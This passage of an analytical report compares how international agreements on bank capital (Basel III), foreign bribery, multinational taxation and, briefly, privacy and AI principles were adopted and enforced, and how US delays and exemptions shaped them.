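The 2010 standard raised the minimum ratio but still let large banks calculate it with risk weights from their own statistical models. Supervisors found that the results varied worryingly from bank to bank. In December 2017 the Committee agreed a final package that restricts the models. Its best-known part is the output floor, which stops a bank's own estimate of its risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5% of the figure the standard method gives. New rules for banks' trading risks followed in January 2019. Members planned to apply everything from January 2022 but delayed this to January 2023 because of the pandemic.

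Most jurisdictions missed that date too. At the end of September 2025, the output floor and the new rules on credit and operational risk were in effect in about 80% of the 27 jurisdictions, and the new trading rules in nearly 40%, according to the Basel Committee (2025). More than 40% of the jurisdictions had brought final standards into effect in the previous twelve months, but this overstates how broad the movement was, because eight of the 27 are EU countries that share a single regulation, which took effect in January 2025. In March 2026 the Committee's overseers said that about 75% of members had implemented the outstanding standards or would do so shortly.

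These percentages count jurisdictions, not banks. The United States is one of the 27 jurisdictions but is home to eight of the 29 banks on the FSB's 2025 list of the world's most systemically important banks. American regulators first proposed their version of the final package in 2023. It went beyond the Basel text and would have raised capital requirements significantly, but it failed after opposition from Congress, the banks and some Federal Reserve governors.

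The regulators issued another proposal on 19 March 2026. According to Mayer Brown, the new Basel rules alone would raise capital requirements for the largest banks by 1.4%, but a separate change to the surcharge on the most important banks would lower them by 3.8%, for a net cut of about 2.4%. The proposal gave no date for banks to comply (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026, *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*). On 1 December, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, Michelle Bowman, told Congress that the central bank should vote on the final rules before the end of the month (Schroeder, 2026, *Bowman*).

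The American delay spread to other countries. In January 2025 Britain's bank regulator, the Prudential Regulation Authority, postponed its rules by a year, to January 2027. Its *PS1/26* (2026) cites uncertainty about when other major jurisdictions would act, as well as concern for competitiveness and growth. British banks that use their own models for trading risk have until January 2028.

The EU has applied the rest of the package since January 2025 but has put off the trading rules twice. EU law allows the European Commission to postpone these rules for up to two years, or soften them for up to three, if other jurisdictions fall behind. Canada and Japan had already introduced them, but the Commission was mainly worried about the United States. After using up both years, it adopted a further measure in June 2026, explained in its *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… amending Regulation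 (EU) No 575/2013* (2026). Unless the European Parliament or the member governments object, the trading rules will apply from January 2027, but until the end of 2029 banks whose capital requirements would rise can use a multiplier to cancel the increase.

Self-help, in which each country responds on its own to what others do, kept the SALT II missile limits in place but had the opposite effect on bank capital rules. When the United States delayed, other members had a reason to delay as well, because a country's banks lose business under strict rules that foreign competitors escape. Nobody could make the United States move faster, and the easiest response for other members was to soften their own rules.

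### Why the G20 could act in 2008 and 2009

The crisis explains much of the early speed. In late 2008 every leader faced the same danger, and no large country could isolate its banks from everyone else's. Voters were furious with bankers, which weakened the usual opposition to regulation. Leaders also wanted common rules because each was about to tighten regulation at home and did not want to drive business abroad.

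The Basel Committee needed more than alarm about the crisis to produce a usable standard in fifteen months. It had been writing capital rules since the 1980s and had already begun to revise some of them when the leaders gave it their mandate. Supervisors also had a manageable number of banks to target. The FSB's first list of the most important banks, in 2011, had 29 entries, and each bank already had a national regulator with power over its licence.

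The history of Basel III offers a rough way to separate the effect of the crisis from that of these other advantages. The same committee wrote the 2010 standard and the final package, by the same method and for much the same members, yet members adopted the first mostly on time and the second years late. One obvious explanation is that the crisis had faded, but there are others. The later rules also fell heavily on trading, where American and European banks compete directly, and banks by then held much more capital, which weakened the case for another increase.

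The G20's later projects fit the crisis explanation fairly well. In 2020 it adopted a plan to make cross-border payments faster and cheaper, again with the FSB in charge. A&O Shearman's *FSB Publishes Consolidated Progress Report for G20 Roadmap on Cross-Border Payments* reports only slight improvement for users since 2023 and says the plan will probably miss its 2027 targets. The FSB has also found gaps and inconsistencies in how its members apply its crypto-asset framework. In a summary of its 2025 review, the FSB acknowledged concerns that governments' commitment to agreed reforms "may not be as strong as it once was".

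The pandemic was also a shared crisis, and it made the G20 act quickly. In April 2020 its finance ministers agreed to suspend debt payments from the poorest countries. But the suspension ended in December 2021, almost no private lenders took part, and it left no lasting rule comparable to Basel III. The main counterexample is the 2021 agreement on taxing multinational companies, which G20 leaders endorsed without the pressure of a banking panic, although the OECD did most of the negotiating.

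The members have since found it harder to agree. When the finance ministers met in Asheville, North Carolina, in September 2026, China did not join the consensus on several paragraphs, including those on trade disruptions, global imbalances and government debt, according to CADE's *G20 supports digital innovation while calling for stronger safeguards* (2026). The United States, which held the presidency, published the text as a chair's statement.

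## The OECD: from a recommendation on bribery to a treaty

Unlike the bank capital rules, which reached national law without a treaty, the ban on bribing foreign officials began as a voluntary OECD recommendation in 1994 and became a treaty, usually called the Anti-Bribery Convention, that took effect in 1999. The same OECD forum wrote both texts and still checks how governments apply them.

| | Foreign bribery |
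|---|---|
| First voluntary text | OECD Recommendation, May 1994 |
| Binding rule | Anti-Bribery Convention, signed December 1997, in force February 1999 |
| States covered | 46 parties |
| Means of enforcement | National prosecutors; peer review with public reports; US cases against foreign companies |
| When a major power refused or left | The United States paused enforcement in 2025 and paid no penalty; China never joined |

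### One country with a ban

In the mid-1970s, after the Watergate scandal exposed secret corporate funds, more than 400 American companies admitted to questionable payments abroad totaling over $300 million. Congress responded with the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA) of 1977, which made it a crime for American companies, and for foreign companies with shares listed in the United States, to bribe foreign officials for business. Most other countries punished bribery of their own officials but not of foreign ones, and some, including Germany, let companies deduct foreign bribes from their taxes.

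American exporters complained that they were losing contracts, so Washington tried to get other countries to adopt the same ban, starting at the UN. A UN committee drafted a treaty in 1979, but the General Assembly never called a conference to finish it. Developing countries wanted to tie it to a wider code of conduct for multinational companies, which rich countries resisted, and the other exporters were reluctant to give up an advantage.

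In 1988 Congress softened parts of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act and told the president to seek an agreement in the OECD. Talks there led to the Recommendation of May 1994, which asked members to act against foreign bribery but let each government choose how. A second recommendation, in 1996, dealt with tax deductions for bribes.

By 1997 the members agreed that foreign bribery should be a crime, but they disagreed on how to commit themselves. France and Germany wanted a treaty, so that everyone would be bound at the same time. American officials suspected that this was a delaying tactic and preferred that each country pass its own law. A revised Recommendation in May 1997 set deadlines of the end of that year for a treaty text and the end of 1998 for national laws. Negotiators adopted the text in November, and 33 countries signed it on 17 December.

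### A narrow duty

The OECD's *Convention on Combating Bribery of Foreign Public Officials in International Business Transactions* (1997) has 17 articles. Article 1 requires each party to make it a crime to offer, promise or give a foreign official an undue advantage in order to win or keep international business. It does not require parties to prosecute foreign officials who take bribes or to act against bribery between private companies.

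Other articles close obvious loopholes. Each country must set penalties comparable to those for bribing its own officials. A country whose law doesn't recognise corporate crime must impose non-criminal fines on companies, and no party may cite bank secrecy as a reason to refuse help with a foreign investigation. Article 5 lets each country choose cases under its normal rules of prosecution, but bars prosecutors from considering "national economic interest", relations with another state or the identity of the suspect.

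The treaty was to enter into force 60 days after five of the ten largest exporters had ratified it, provided that those five made up at least 60% of the ten countries' combined exports. An annex lists the shares:

| Exporter | Share of the ten countries' exports, 1990–1996 |
|---|---|
| United States | 19.7% |
| Germany | 17.5% |
| Japan | 14.6% |
| France | 9.5% |
| United Kingdom | 8.3% |
| Italy | 7.7% |
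| Canada | 6.3% |
| South Korea | 5.6% |
| Netherlands | 5.6% |
| Belgium and Luxembourg (counted as one) | 5.4% |

Under this formula, no government had to ban bribery while most of its main competitors were still free to pay bribes. No two countries could block the treaty, because even without the United States and Germany, the other eight had almost 63% of the ten countries' exports. The three largest exporters could have blocked it together, but then any two countries that had ratified could agree from 1999 to apply it between themselves.

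By mid-December 1998 Japan, Germany, the United States and the United Kingdom had ratified. Their combined share was 60.1%, just enough, but a fifth country still had to ratify. Canada did so on 17 December, according to the OECD's (2024) list of ratifications, and the Convention entered into force on 15 February 1999, 14 months after the signing and less than five years after the first Recommendation.

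### Why exporters could agree

Suppose two firms from different countries have equal chances of winning a contract that would bring $10 million in profit, but a $2 million bribe wins it if only one of them pays. If neither pays, each can expect $5 million. If one pays, it makes $8 million and its rival gets nothing. If both pay, their chances are equal again and each can expect $3 million. Each firm does better by paying, whatever its rival does, but both would do better if neither could pay. A ban in only one country, such as the American one, just shifts contracts to firms from countries without a ban.

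The countries that could solve this problem were the ones whose companies paid the bribes, and most of the large exporters were already in the OECD. They didn't need the consent of the governments whose officials took the money, and they weren't negotiating any other dispute about multinationals at the same time. At the UN, exporters and host countries had to agree, but they wanted different things.

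Membership was only part of the reason, since the OECD had much the same large exporters in the 1980s and made no such agreement then. By the mid-1990s, corruption scandals in Italy, France and elsewhere had made bribery harder to defend at home, the campaign group Transparency International had started work, and the Clinton administration was pressing the other members hard to act.

The UN later adopted its own treaty, the 2003 Convention against Corruption, which covers far more kinds of corruption than the OECD's and has about 190 parties, including China and India. Its review process is less strict, since a government can keep the full report on itself private. India ratified the convention in 2011, but Transparency International's *Exporting Corruption 2022* (2022) found that the country still had no law against foreign bribery.

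### Peer review without a blacklist

Article 12 of the Convention commits the parties to monitoring by the OECD's Working Group on Bribery, in which they all sit, but the Convention created no court. Two member countries lead each review. Phase 1 checked whether a country's new law met the Convention's terms. In Phase 2, visiting examiners asked prosecutors, judges and companies how the law worked in practice. Phase 3, from 2010, concentrated on enforcement, and Phase 4, from 2016, on each country's weaknesses.

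The government under review can dispute the findings but cannot veto them, and the Group publishes every report. If little changes, the Group can demand extra reports or send a mission to meet ministers, as it did with Slovenia in February 2025. As a last resort, it can warn businesses to take extra care when dealing with companies from that country. These measures don't worry banks the way FATF's grey list does, so a government that ignores the Group risks mainly embarrassment.

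That has usually been enough to change laws, but often not to produce prosecutions. In June 2024 the OECD credited Türkiye with much higher fines for companies, but noted that the country had never held anyone liable for foreign bribery and had not investigated most allegations. Belga News Agency's *OECD* similarly reports that Belgium had improved its law since 2013 but had convicted five individuals and no companies in that time.

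### Who enforces the ban

By the end of 2024, parties had punished at least 752 individuals and 315 companies in criminal proceedings for foreign bribery, according to the OECD's *5 key data insights on how the worlds largest economies are combatting* (2026). They had imposed another 201 sanctions in civil and administrative cases. Thirty of the 46 parties had punished someone, while the other 16 had reported no sanctions of any kind in more than 25 years.

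A few countries did most of the enforcement up to the end of 2021, according to OECD (2022) figures. The United States, with about 9% of world exports, accounted for 155 of the 264 companies punished in criminal cases, or 59%. France came next with 23. Japan, one of the three largest exporters when the treaty was written, had punished two companies and 13 individuals.

Germany accounted for 354 of the 687 individuals, more than half. But its count includes some related offences and cases that prosecutors dropped in return for a payment, for example to a charity, so it isn't comparable with a count of convictions elsewhere.

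Criminal sanctions on individuals fell from about 30 a year to 22 between 2022 and 2024, while those on companies rose from about 12 a year to 17. The OECD attributes the rise to wider use of settlements, in which a company pays and promises reforms without a full trial.

Transparency International rates countries' enforcement against foreign bribery by their investigations, charges and sanctions over four years, relative to their share of world exports. In 2022 it rated 47 large exporters and found only two active enforcers, the United States and Switzerland, which together had 11.8% of world exports. It placed another 38, with 55% of exports, in its two lowest categories. Nobody knows how much foreign bribery there is, so the method can't distinguish a country that ignores bribery from one whose companies seldom bribe. Still, it is hard to believe that most of those 38 countries rated low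 because their companies are honest.

American prosecutors also punished other countries' companies. In 1998 Congress extended the FCPA beyond foreign companies listed in the United States to any foreigner who commits part of the crime on American soil. In December 2008 the German engineering company Siemens agreed to pay $800 million to the American authorities, on top of a similar total in Germany. That was the first of 31 cases up to March 2026 in which several countries coordinated their penalties, according to anticor.world's (2026) summary of OECD research. A company that wanted access to American investors therefore had reason to obey the ban even if its own government never prosecuted.

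### BAE Systems and the limits of peer pressure

In 2004 Britain's Serious Fraud Office began to investigate whether the arms manufacturer BAE Systems had bribed Saudi officials to win fighter aircraft contracts worth tens of billions of pounds. When investigators sought access to Swiss bank accounts, Saudi representatives threatened to end cooperation against terrorism and to drop another aircraft order. The Office closed the investigation in December 2006.

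Ministers knew about Article 5. They said the reason was national security, which the article doesn't mention, and not the aircraft order or good relations with Saudi Arabia. The Working Group expressed serious concern within weeks and then ordered an extra review of the United Kingdom. In its report of October 2008, the group criticised the country for failing to replace bribery laws that dated from 1889 to 1916, and said that foreign partners might have to apply extra checks to British companies.

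The Saudi case stayed closed after Britain's highest court ruled in July 2008 that the Office had acted lawfully. But in 2010 Parliament passed the Bribery Act, which makes a company liable if it fails to prevent bribery on its behalf. Transparency International's *OECD Anti-Bribery Convention at 25* attributes much of the Convention's impact by that year to pressure from the Group and campaigning by civil society. In Britain the Group's pressure probably sped up a reform that governments had promised for a decade, though the scandal also embarrassed them.

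The largest penalty came from the United States, where BAE pleaded guilty in 2010 to making false statements, including some about its anti-corruption controls, and paid $400 million. A British court fined it £500,000 over accounting records for a radar sale to Tanzania.

### The American pause

On 10 February 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to stop enforcing the FCPA for 180 days while it rewrote its policy. He claimed that enforcement damaged American businesses and obstructed foreign policy, according to the Global Anticorruption Blog's *The Trump Administration's Enforcement of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act* (2025). Some trials went ahead, but prosecutors dropped a case against two former executives of the technology company Cognizant.

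When the Working Group met the following month, other parties expressed concern about what the order meant for the Convention, and the Group invited the United States to report back in June (OECD, 2025). The Justice Department did not attend, according to *A Year Later* (Nephew, 2026). No stronger measure available to the Group would have made much difference, since a warning about a country's companies would put little pressure on the world's largest economy.

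The pause ended early, in June 2025, with new guidelines. IBA Global Insight's *Trump's 'America First' stamp on foreign bribery enforcement* describes their priorities as national security, American economic interests and cases linked to cartels. A published policy of choosing cases partly by the harm to American business is hard to reconcile with Article 5, even though the Convention allows prosecutors to choose among cases.

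About half of the Justice Department's active cases had ended by then, according to Nephew. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces the FCPA against listed companies, brought no cases under it in 2025. The government settled with three companies that year, two of which had reported themselves in earlier years. Companies report themselves because they expect a smaller penalty than if investigators find the bribe first. If they stop expecting investigators to find it, self-reported cases will also stop, but the decline will take years to appear in the statistics.

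Some enforcement has continued. The Justice Department won a trial in February 2026, and in October a former manager at an aircraft maintenance company pleaded guilty to charges first announced in 2013, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026* (2026). A 2023 US law, which the Convention does not require, makes it a crime for foreign officials to demand bribes. WilmerHale's *DOJ Announces First Enforcement of the Foreign Extortion Prevention Act* (2026) reports that the Department brought its first case under that law in November.

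The treaty and the statute both remained in force through the pause, which gives companies some reason for caution. Prosecutors generally have five years to bring an FCPA bribery charge, so the next administration could prosecute a bribe paid in 2025. An executive order can suspend enforcement, but only Congress can repeal the Act, and the United States would have to give a year's notice to leave the Convention.

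Britain and the EU delayed the final Basel rules when the United States did, but the first European response on bribery was to strengthen enforcement. Britain, France and Switzerland set up a joint prosecutors' task force in March 2025. France settled a case with Estonian and Ukrainian help late that year, and in May 2026 Britain agreed its first foreign bribery settlement of this kind with a company in five years. The International Bar Association's *Designing Phase 5 of the OECD anti-bribery monitoring cycle* describes the direction of these cases as clear but the model as "untested". Ukraine also joined the Working Group in December 2025, and Indonesia, Mauritius and Thailand asked to accede to the Convention that year.

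The three task force countries would have to do much more to match American enforcement. By the end of 2021 they had punished 51 companies between them in criminal cases, a third of the American total, and none of them has a stock market that foreign companies need as much as the American one.

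## The OECD and the G20: taxing digital companies

In October 2021, 136 countries and territories working through the OECD agreed to change how governments tax multinational companies, in two parts called pillars. Pillar One would let each country tax a share of the profits that the largest companies make from customers there. Like the ban on foreign bribery, it needed a treaty, which no country has signed. Pillar Two set a minimum tax rate of 15% and needed only national laws. More than 40 countries have put it into law, but since January 2026 American companies have been exempt from much of it.

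| | Profit-shifting measures | Pillar One | Pillar Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| First voluntary text | Plan of 15 actions, July 2013; detailed measures, October 2015 | Statement of October 2021 | Statement of October 2021 |
| Binding rule | Treaty signed June 2017, in force July 2018; national laws | None; the treaty never opened for signature | No treaty; an EU directive of December 2022 and national laws, mostly in effect from 2024 |
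| States covered | About 100 signatories to the treaty; 147 members committed to the minimum standards | None | 46 countries and territories with a recognised domestic top-up tax in January 2026 |
| Means of enforcement | Peer review; the EU's tax blacklist | None in force | Other countries can collect tax that one country leaves uncollected |
| When a major power refused or left | The United States never signed the treaty, which took effect among the others | The treaty could not enter into force without the United States | The United States withdrew its support in 2025 and obtained an exemption in 2026 |

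### Profits without a taxable presence

Bajpai (2026), in *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained*, traces the old rules to model treaties that the League of Nations produced in 1928. Under later treaties based on these models, a country can tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a "permanent establishment" there, such as an office or a factory. An online advertising company run from abroad can therefore sell €1 billion of advertisements in a country and owe no tax there on the profit.

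Companies that do have a local subsidiary can often move its profits. Suppose a French subsidiary earns €100 million before paying €90 million to a sister company in a tax haven to use the group's software. France can then tax only €10 million. Under the arm's length principle, tax law requires the sister company to charge what an unrelated firm would. But nobody else sells that software, so tax inspectors have little to compare the price with.

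In 2015 the OECD estimated the worldwide loss from this kind of avoidance at $100 billion to $240 billion a year. Bajpai cites an estimate of $311 billion from the Tax Justice Network, a campaign group.

### From the G20 to the Inclusive Framework

After the financial crisis, voters facing spending cuts had little patience with companies that paid almost no tax. G20 leaders backed the OECD's work on profit shifting at their summit in Los Cabos, Mexico, in June 2012. That November, British members of parliament questioned executives from Google, Amazon and Starbucks about their companies' tax bills. In July 2013 the OECD published a plan of 15 actions against base erosion and profit shifting (BEPS), and the G20 leaders endorsed it in September.

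The OECD delivered detailed measures in October 2015. Governments made four of them minimum standards, subject to peer review. One requires multinationals with at least €750 million in revenue to give tax authorities a country-by-country account of their profits, taxes and staff. Another stops companies from routing income through a country just to use its tax treaties.

Some of the measures required changing about 3,000 bilateral treaties. To avoid renegotiating them one by one, governments wrote a single treaty that amends many of them. Nearly 70 countries and territories joined at the signing ceremony in June 2017, and it entered into force in July 2018. The United States never signed, but the others could go ahead because the new treaty changes an existing one only if both of its parties have joined.

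The first of the 15 actions dealt with digital business and produced no agreed rule. Governments could not separate digital companies from the rest of the economy, and they disagreed about whether a country should have the right to tax a company solely because it had customers there.

In 2016 the OECD opened the project to any country that would accept the minimum standards. The resulting body, the Inclusive Framework, had 137 members by October 2020 and now has 147. The OECD's *International community renews commitment to address tax challenges* describes them as negotiating "on an equal footing". But as with FATF, most members had no part in writing the standards they accepted on joining. The EU also put pressure on small countries from 2017, when it began publishing a tax blacklist that took the minimum standards into account.

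### Pillar One in numbers

Pillar One would cover companies with worldwide revenue above €20 billion and a profit margin above 10%, except in mining, oil and regulated finance. The OECD's *Statement on a Two-Pillar Solution to Address the Tax Challenges* (2021) would give countries where such a company has customers the right to tax a quarter of its profit above that margin, divided according to its sales in each country.

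Suppose a company makes €30 billion in profit on €100 billion in revenue. The first €10 billion stays under the old rules. A quarter of the other €20 billion, or €5 billion, goes to the market countries. A country with 4% of the company's sales can tax 4% of that €5 billion, or €200 million, even if the company has no office there. At a 25% tax rate, it collects €50 million. The countries that tax this profit today would have to exempt it or give a credit for the tax paid elsewhere.

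The plan broke with the arm's length principle, as the South Centre (2021), an organisation of developing countries, acknowledged, but its scope was narrow. The BEPS Monitoring Group's *Statement on a Two-Pillar Solution to Address the Tax Challenges*, which analyses the July 2021 version, calls the plan a stop-gap that would cover only around a hundred companies.

In return, every party would have to abolish its digital services taxes, which several governments had introduced on the revenue of large technology companies while they waited for a common rule. Britain charges 2% (Ingham, 2026, *Trump threatens 100% tariff on countries that tax US tech giants*). If all €4 billion of the example company's sales in the country were taxable at that rate, a digital services tax would raise €80 million, compared with €50 million under Pillar One. The country might still collect more overall under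 Pillar One by taxing large drug or car companies that pay no digital services tax, but it could only estimate that revenue, whereas it was already collecting the digital services tax.

### A treaty that one country could block

The 2021 timetable called for a signing ceremony by mid-2022 and entry into force in 2023. The OECD did not publish a treaty text until October 2023, and Brazil, Colombia and India objected to parts of it. Negotiators then aimed to open it for signature by the end of June 2024 but missed that date too.

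The treaty could take effect only if at least 30 countries ratified it and together held at least 600 of 999 points. The treaty allocated these points by where the affected companies had their headquarters. The United States had 486 points and all other countries together had 513, so the treaty could not take effect without US ratification, which would probably have needed the Senate's approval.

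The Anti-Bribery Convention used a similar formula, but no two countries could block that treaty. Even with a lower threshold, Pillar One would have depended on the consent of the United States, which stood to give up the most taxing rights. Almost half the companies were American, and if the United States stayed out, it could go on taxing the profit that other countries had begun to tax.

By the end of October 2026, the Inclusive Framework's members had asked the OECD for a plan to continue work on taxing the digital economy, according to Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy*. The G20 had endorsed the original project 13 years earlier.

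### Pillar Two in numbers

Pillar Two applies to groups with at least €750 million in annual revenue. If the tax a group pays in a country is less than 15% of its profit there, one or more governments collect the difference as a top-up tax. Before the top-up is calculated, the group can deduct from that profit a small allowance for real activity, which will eventually be 5% of its payroll and 5% of the value of its buildings and equipment in the country.

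Take a German group whose subsidiary in a low-tax country makes €100 million and pays €5 million in tax, a rate of 5%. The subsidiary has a payroll of €20 million and €40 million in equipment, so the long-run allowance is €1 million plus €2 million. The top-up tax is:

(15% − 5%) × (€100 million − €3 million) = €9.7 million

RSM US, an accounting firm, sets out the order in which countries can collect it:

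1. The low-tax country can charge a domestic top-up tax.
2. If it doesn't, Germany can charge the parent company under the income inclusion rule.
3. If Germany has no such rule either, other countries where the group operates can collect the money under the undertaxed profits rule, dividing it according to the group's staff and equipment in each.

If a low-tax country refuses to take part, the group still pays the €9.7 million, but to another government. The 2021 statement let members choose whether to adopt these rules but required them all to accept other members' use of them. Most countries could therefore start without waiting for the rest.

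Ireland shows how this changes a government's interests. It had attracted American companies with a 12.5% tax rate and did not join the first version of the agreement in July 2021. It joined in October and later introduced a domestic top-up tax. The government now expects the higher rate to bring in €5 billion next year and €3 billion a year in the longer term, according to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026).

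Governments had hoped to legislate in 2022 and start in 2023, but most started in 2024. EU tax laws need the agreement of every member government, and first Poland and then Hungary held up the directive, which the EU adopted in December 2022. South Korea legislated the same month. The OECD's record of national laws that meet the common standard listed 29 income inclusion rules and 30 domestic top-up taxes in March 2025, RegFollower reports, and 44 and 46 in January 2026, according to IBFD's *OECD Issues Tax Report to G20 Finance Ministers, Central Bank Governors*. Part of the increase came from the OECD recognising laws that already existed. By the end of 2025 neither China nor India had legislated.

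Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan and Sri Lanka were the only Inclusive Framework members that stayed out of the October 2021 agreement (RegFollower, 2021). Despite this, Kenya later introduced its own top-up tax. The OECD's May 2026 update includes Kenya, along with the Bahamas and Kuwait, according to Bloomberg Tax's *OECD Announces Pillar 2 Global Minimum Tax Common Understanding* (2026).

### The American exemption

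The Biden administration helped negotiate the 2021 agreement but could not get Congress to adopt Pillar Two. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump declared that the agreement had no force in the United States unless Congress acted, and ordered officials to prepare measures against foreign taxes that fell disproportionately on American companies.

That did not stop other countries from applying Pillar Two to those companies. Republicans in Congress objected most strongly to the undertaxed profits rule, which could apply even to profits that an American company made at home. This was possible because, although the federal corporate tax rate is 21%, credits for research and other activities can bring a company's actual rate below 15%.

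In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a tax bill containing Section 899, which would have retaliated against countries with such rules by raising American taxes on their investors and companies by up to 20 percentage points. At the end of June the other G7 governments agreed to exempt American groups from the income inclusion and undertaxed profits rules, and Congress removed Section 899 from the bill. The G20 then asked the Inclusive Framework to work out the details, according to the Government of Ireland's *OECD Side-by-Side Agreement Statement* (2026).

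All 147 members agreed to the resulting "side-by-side" package on 5 January 2026. The official reason is that the United States already taxes its companies' domestic and foreign profits firmly enough (Mayer Brown, 2026). Any country with a comparable tax system can qualify, but only the United States qualified on the day of the agreement, RSM reports. The exemption covers financial years beginning in 2026 or later. American groups stay under the full rules for 2024 and 2025, according to Grant Thornton, and they must still pay other countries' domestic top-up taxes.

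Suppose the group in the earlier example is American. If the low-tax country has a domestic top-up tax, it still collects the €9.7 million. If it has no such tax, no other country can collect the money under Pillar Two. The United States has its own minimum tax on foreign profits, but it applies to a company's combined foreign profits. If the group also makes €100 million in Germany and pays 30% there, its average foreign rate is 17.5%. Under the rules that took effect in 2026, a company usually owes nothing more once its average reaches about 14%, so the profit in the low-tax country would still be taxed at only 5%.

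Pillar Two has nevertheless lasted better than Pillar One. It took effect without American ratification, and American companies owed tax under the full rules for two years. Much of this is due to its design, but Pillar Two was also easier to agree on. A government that adopts it can raise money or protect its tax base, whereas Pillar One required the countries that host large companies to give up revenue.

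Other countries could apply Pillar Two against a holdout only as long as the holdout could not penalize them for it. Access to American investors had helped to enforce the bribery ban on foreign companies. With Section 899, Congress threatened to make that access more expensive for countries that enforced a tax rule, and the other G7 governments conceded within weeks. The United States could respond the same way if other countries tried to apply an AI rule to American companies.

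### Did the exemption hollow out the minimum tax?

Critics think the exemption defeats the purpose of Pillar Two. According to RegFollower, they argue that it lets powerful multinationals off, weakens countries' control over their own taxes and locks in billions in lost revenue. Companies from other countries now face stricter rules than their American competitors, so those countries' governments have a reason to seek similar exemptions or soften their own laws.

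The exemption also changes the incentives of low-tax countries. Before 2026, they gained nothing by undertaxing American groups, because another government would collect the difference. Now a low-tax country could repeal its domestic top-up tax and offer those groups a lower rate.

The package contains some protection against this. KPMG (2026) explains that a country that exempts only American groups from its top-up tax risks losing the OECD's recognition of that tax, and other governments could then tax the non-American groups again. To compete for American investment, the country would have to repeal the tax for everyone and let other governments tax the European and Asian groups. Repeal would be a bad choice for a country with investors from many countries, but it might suit one that mainly hosts American companies.

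The critics are right that, for American groups, the exemption removed the pressure on holdouts. But it left in place the domestic top-up taxes, which raise money for the countries where those groups book their profits. Ireland still expects billions of euros from its version. The OECD (2025) says the package preserves the gains of the minimum tax, and members are due to finish reviewing its effects by 2029. If low-tax countries repeal their top-up taxes before then, the critics' other objections will also have proved correct.

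### Digital services taxes and tariffs

The Pillar One treaty never took effect, so countries never had to abolish their digital services taxes. The 2021 statement's pause on new ones expired at the end of 2023. More than a dozen countries have imposed such a tax, according to Xinhua's *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax* (2026).

The United States has repeatedly threatened tariffs on countries that tax digital companies. In 2020 it announced tariffs on French cosmetics and handbags over France's 3% tax, then suspended them before they took effect. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over a similar tax. Canada dropped the tax two days later, the day before companies' first payments were due.

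On 26 June 2026 Trump threatened an immediate 100% tariff on all goods from any country that imposed a digital services tax on American companies, and said it would override existing trade deals. According to *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes* (Stan, 2026), the EU had ratified such a deal the day before but did not back down. Trump's legal power to carry out the threat was uncertain, because in February the Supreme Court had struck down tariffs the administration had imposed under emergency powers.

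A government can adopt a digital services tax without other countries' ratification, but it also faces retaliation alone. Canada was in a weak position to resist US pressure because it sends most of its exports to the United States.

### The UN tax convention

Before the American exemption, many developing countries had already concluded that the OECD would not give them a fair share of taxing rights. In 2022 Nigeria, on behalf of the African states, proposed a General Assembly resolution that led to negotiations on a UN tax convention. Bajpai writes that eight countries voted against the convention's terms of reference in 2024: Australia, Canada, Israel, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The EU countries abstained. The United States walked out of the talks in February 2025 and has said it will oppose whatever they produce.

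The negotiators are working on a framework convention and two protocols, one on cross-border services and one on tax disputes, all of them binding. They began their sixth session in Nairobi on 30 November 2026 and are due to send final texts to the General Assembly in September 2027. The United Nations' *Co-Lead’s Draft Framework Convention Template* (January 2026) recognises that countries where a company has its markets have a right to tax part of its income. Pillar One rests on the same principle, but the template lacks its formula for calculating the amount.

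The August session moved the talks to line-by-line drafting but brought no breakthrough on substance, according to Africa Confidential's *African negotiators claim ground in global tax battle* (2026). In Nairobi, Zambia, speaking for the African Group, proposed that the draft should call on governments to "adopt" rather than "explore" measures against harmful tax practices. Mexico, Switzerland, Belgium, Spain and Austria opposed the change, as the Tax Justice Network's *UN tax convention* (2025) recorded on 4 December. Eurodad, a network of campaign groups, complains in *UN Tax Convention negotiations* (2026) that the July draft lacked provisions to ensure compliance or deal with countries that refuse to cooperate.

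A majority of UN members could adopt a convention over American objections, but it would bind only the countries that joined. Their existing tax treaties with the United States and other countries that stayed out would still limit what they could tax. Some governments therefore want the convention to oblige its parties to renegotiate those treaties, according to Law360's *Nations Defend UN Tax Pact Requiring Treaty Renegotiations*. But the United States could refuse, and a party to the convention would then have to keep the old limits or cancel its treaty with the United States. Cancelling would leave its own companies and investors without the treaty's protection against double taxation.

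## OECD privacy guidelines and AI principles that others turned into law

The OECD issued only voluntary recommendations on privacy and AI, and other lawmakers, most of them European, wrote the binding rules. In the tax negotiations, by contrast, the governments that wrote the agreement also had to put it into force. A treaty and two generations of EU law followed the OECD's Privacy Guidelines of September 1980. The EU took its definition of an AI system, but few of its safety duties, from the OECD's AI Principles of May 2019.

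| | Privacy | AI |
|---|---|---|
| First voluntary text | OECD Privacy Guidelines, September 1980 | OECD AI Principles, May 2019 |
| Binding rule | Convention 108, opened January 1981, in force October 1985; EU directive of 1995; General Data Protection Regulation, applied from May 2018 | EU AI Act, in force August 2024; Framework Convention on AI, opened September 2024, not in force |
| States covered | About 55 parties to Convention 108; 30 countries under the EU regulation | 27 under the AI Act; 20 countries and the EU have signed the Framework Convention |
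| Means of enforcement | Fines; limits on sending data abroad | Fines under the AI Act; reports to other parties under the Framework Convention |
| When a major power refused or left | The United States passed no general privacy law, and its companies needed special arrangements to receive European data | The United States signed the Framework Convention but has not ratified it; China has not signed |

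### A dispute over data flows

Sweden passed the first national data protection law in 1973, and West Germany, France and several other European countries had followed by 1980. Under the Swedish law, anyone who wanted to send computer files about people out of the country needed permission from a government inspectorate. European officials worried that companies would otherwise move their files to countries without rules. American companies dominated the computer industry and sold data processing to European customers, and American officials suspected that Europe's real aim was to protect its own firms. The United States had privacy laws for federal agencies and credit bureaus but none for business in general, so strict European export rules could have shut out many of its companies.

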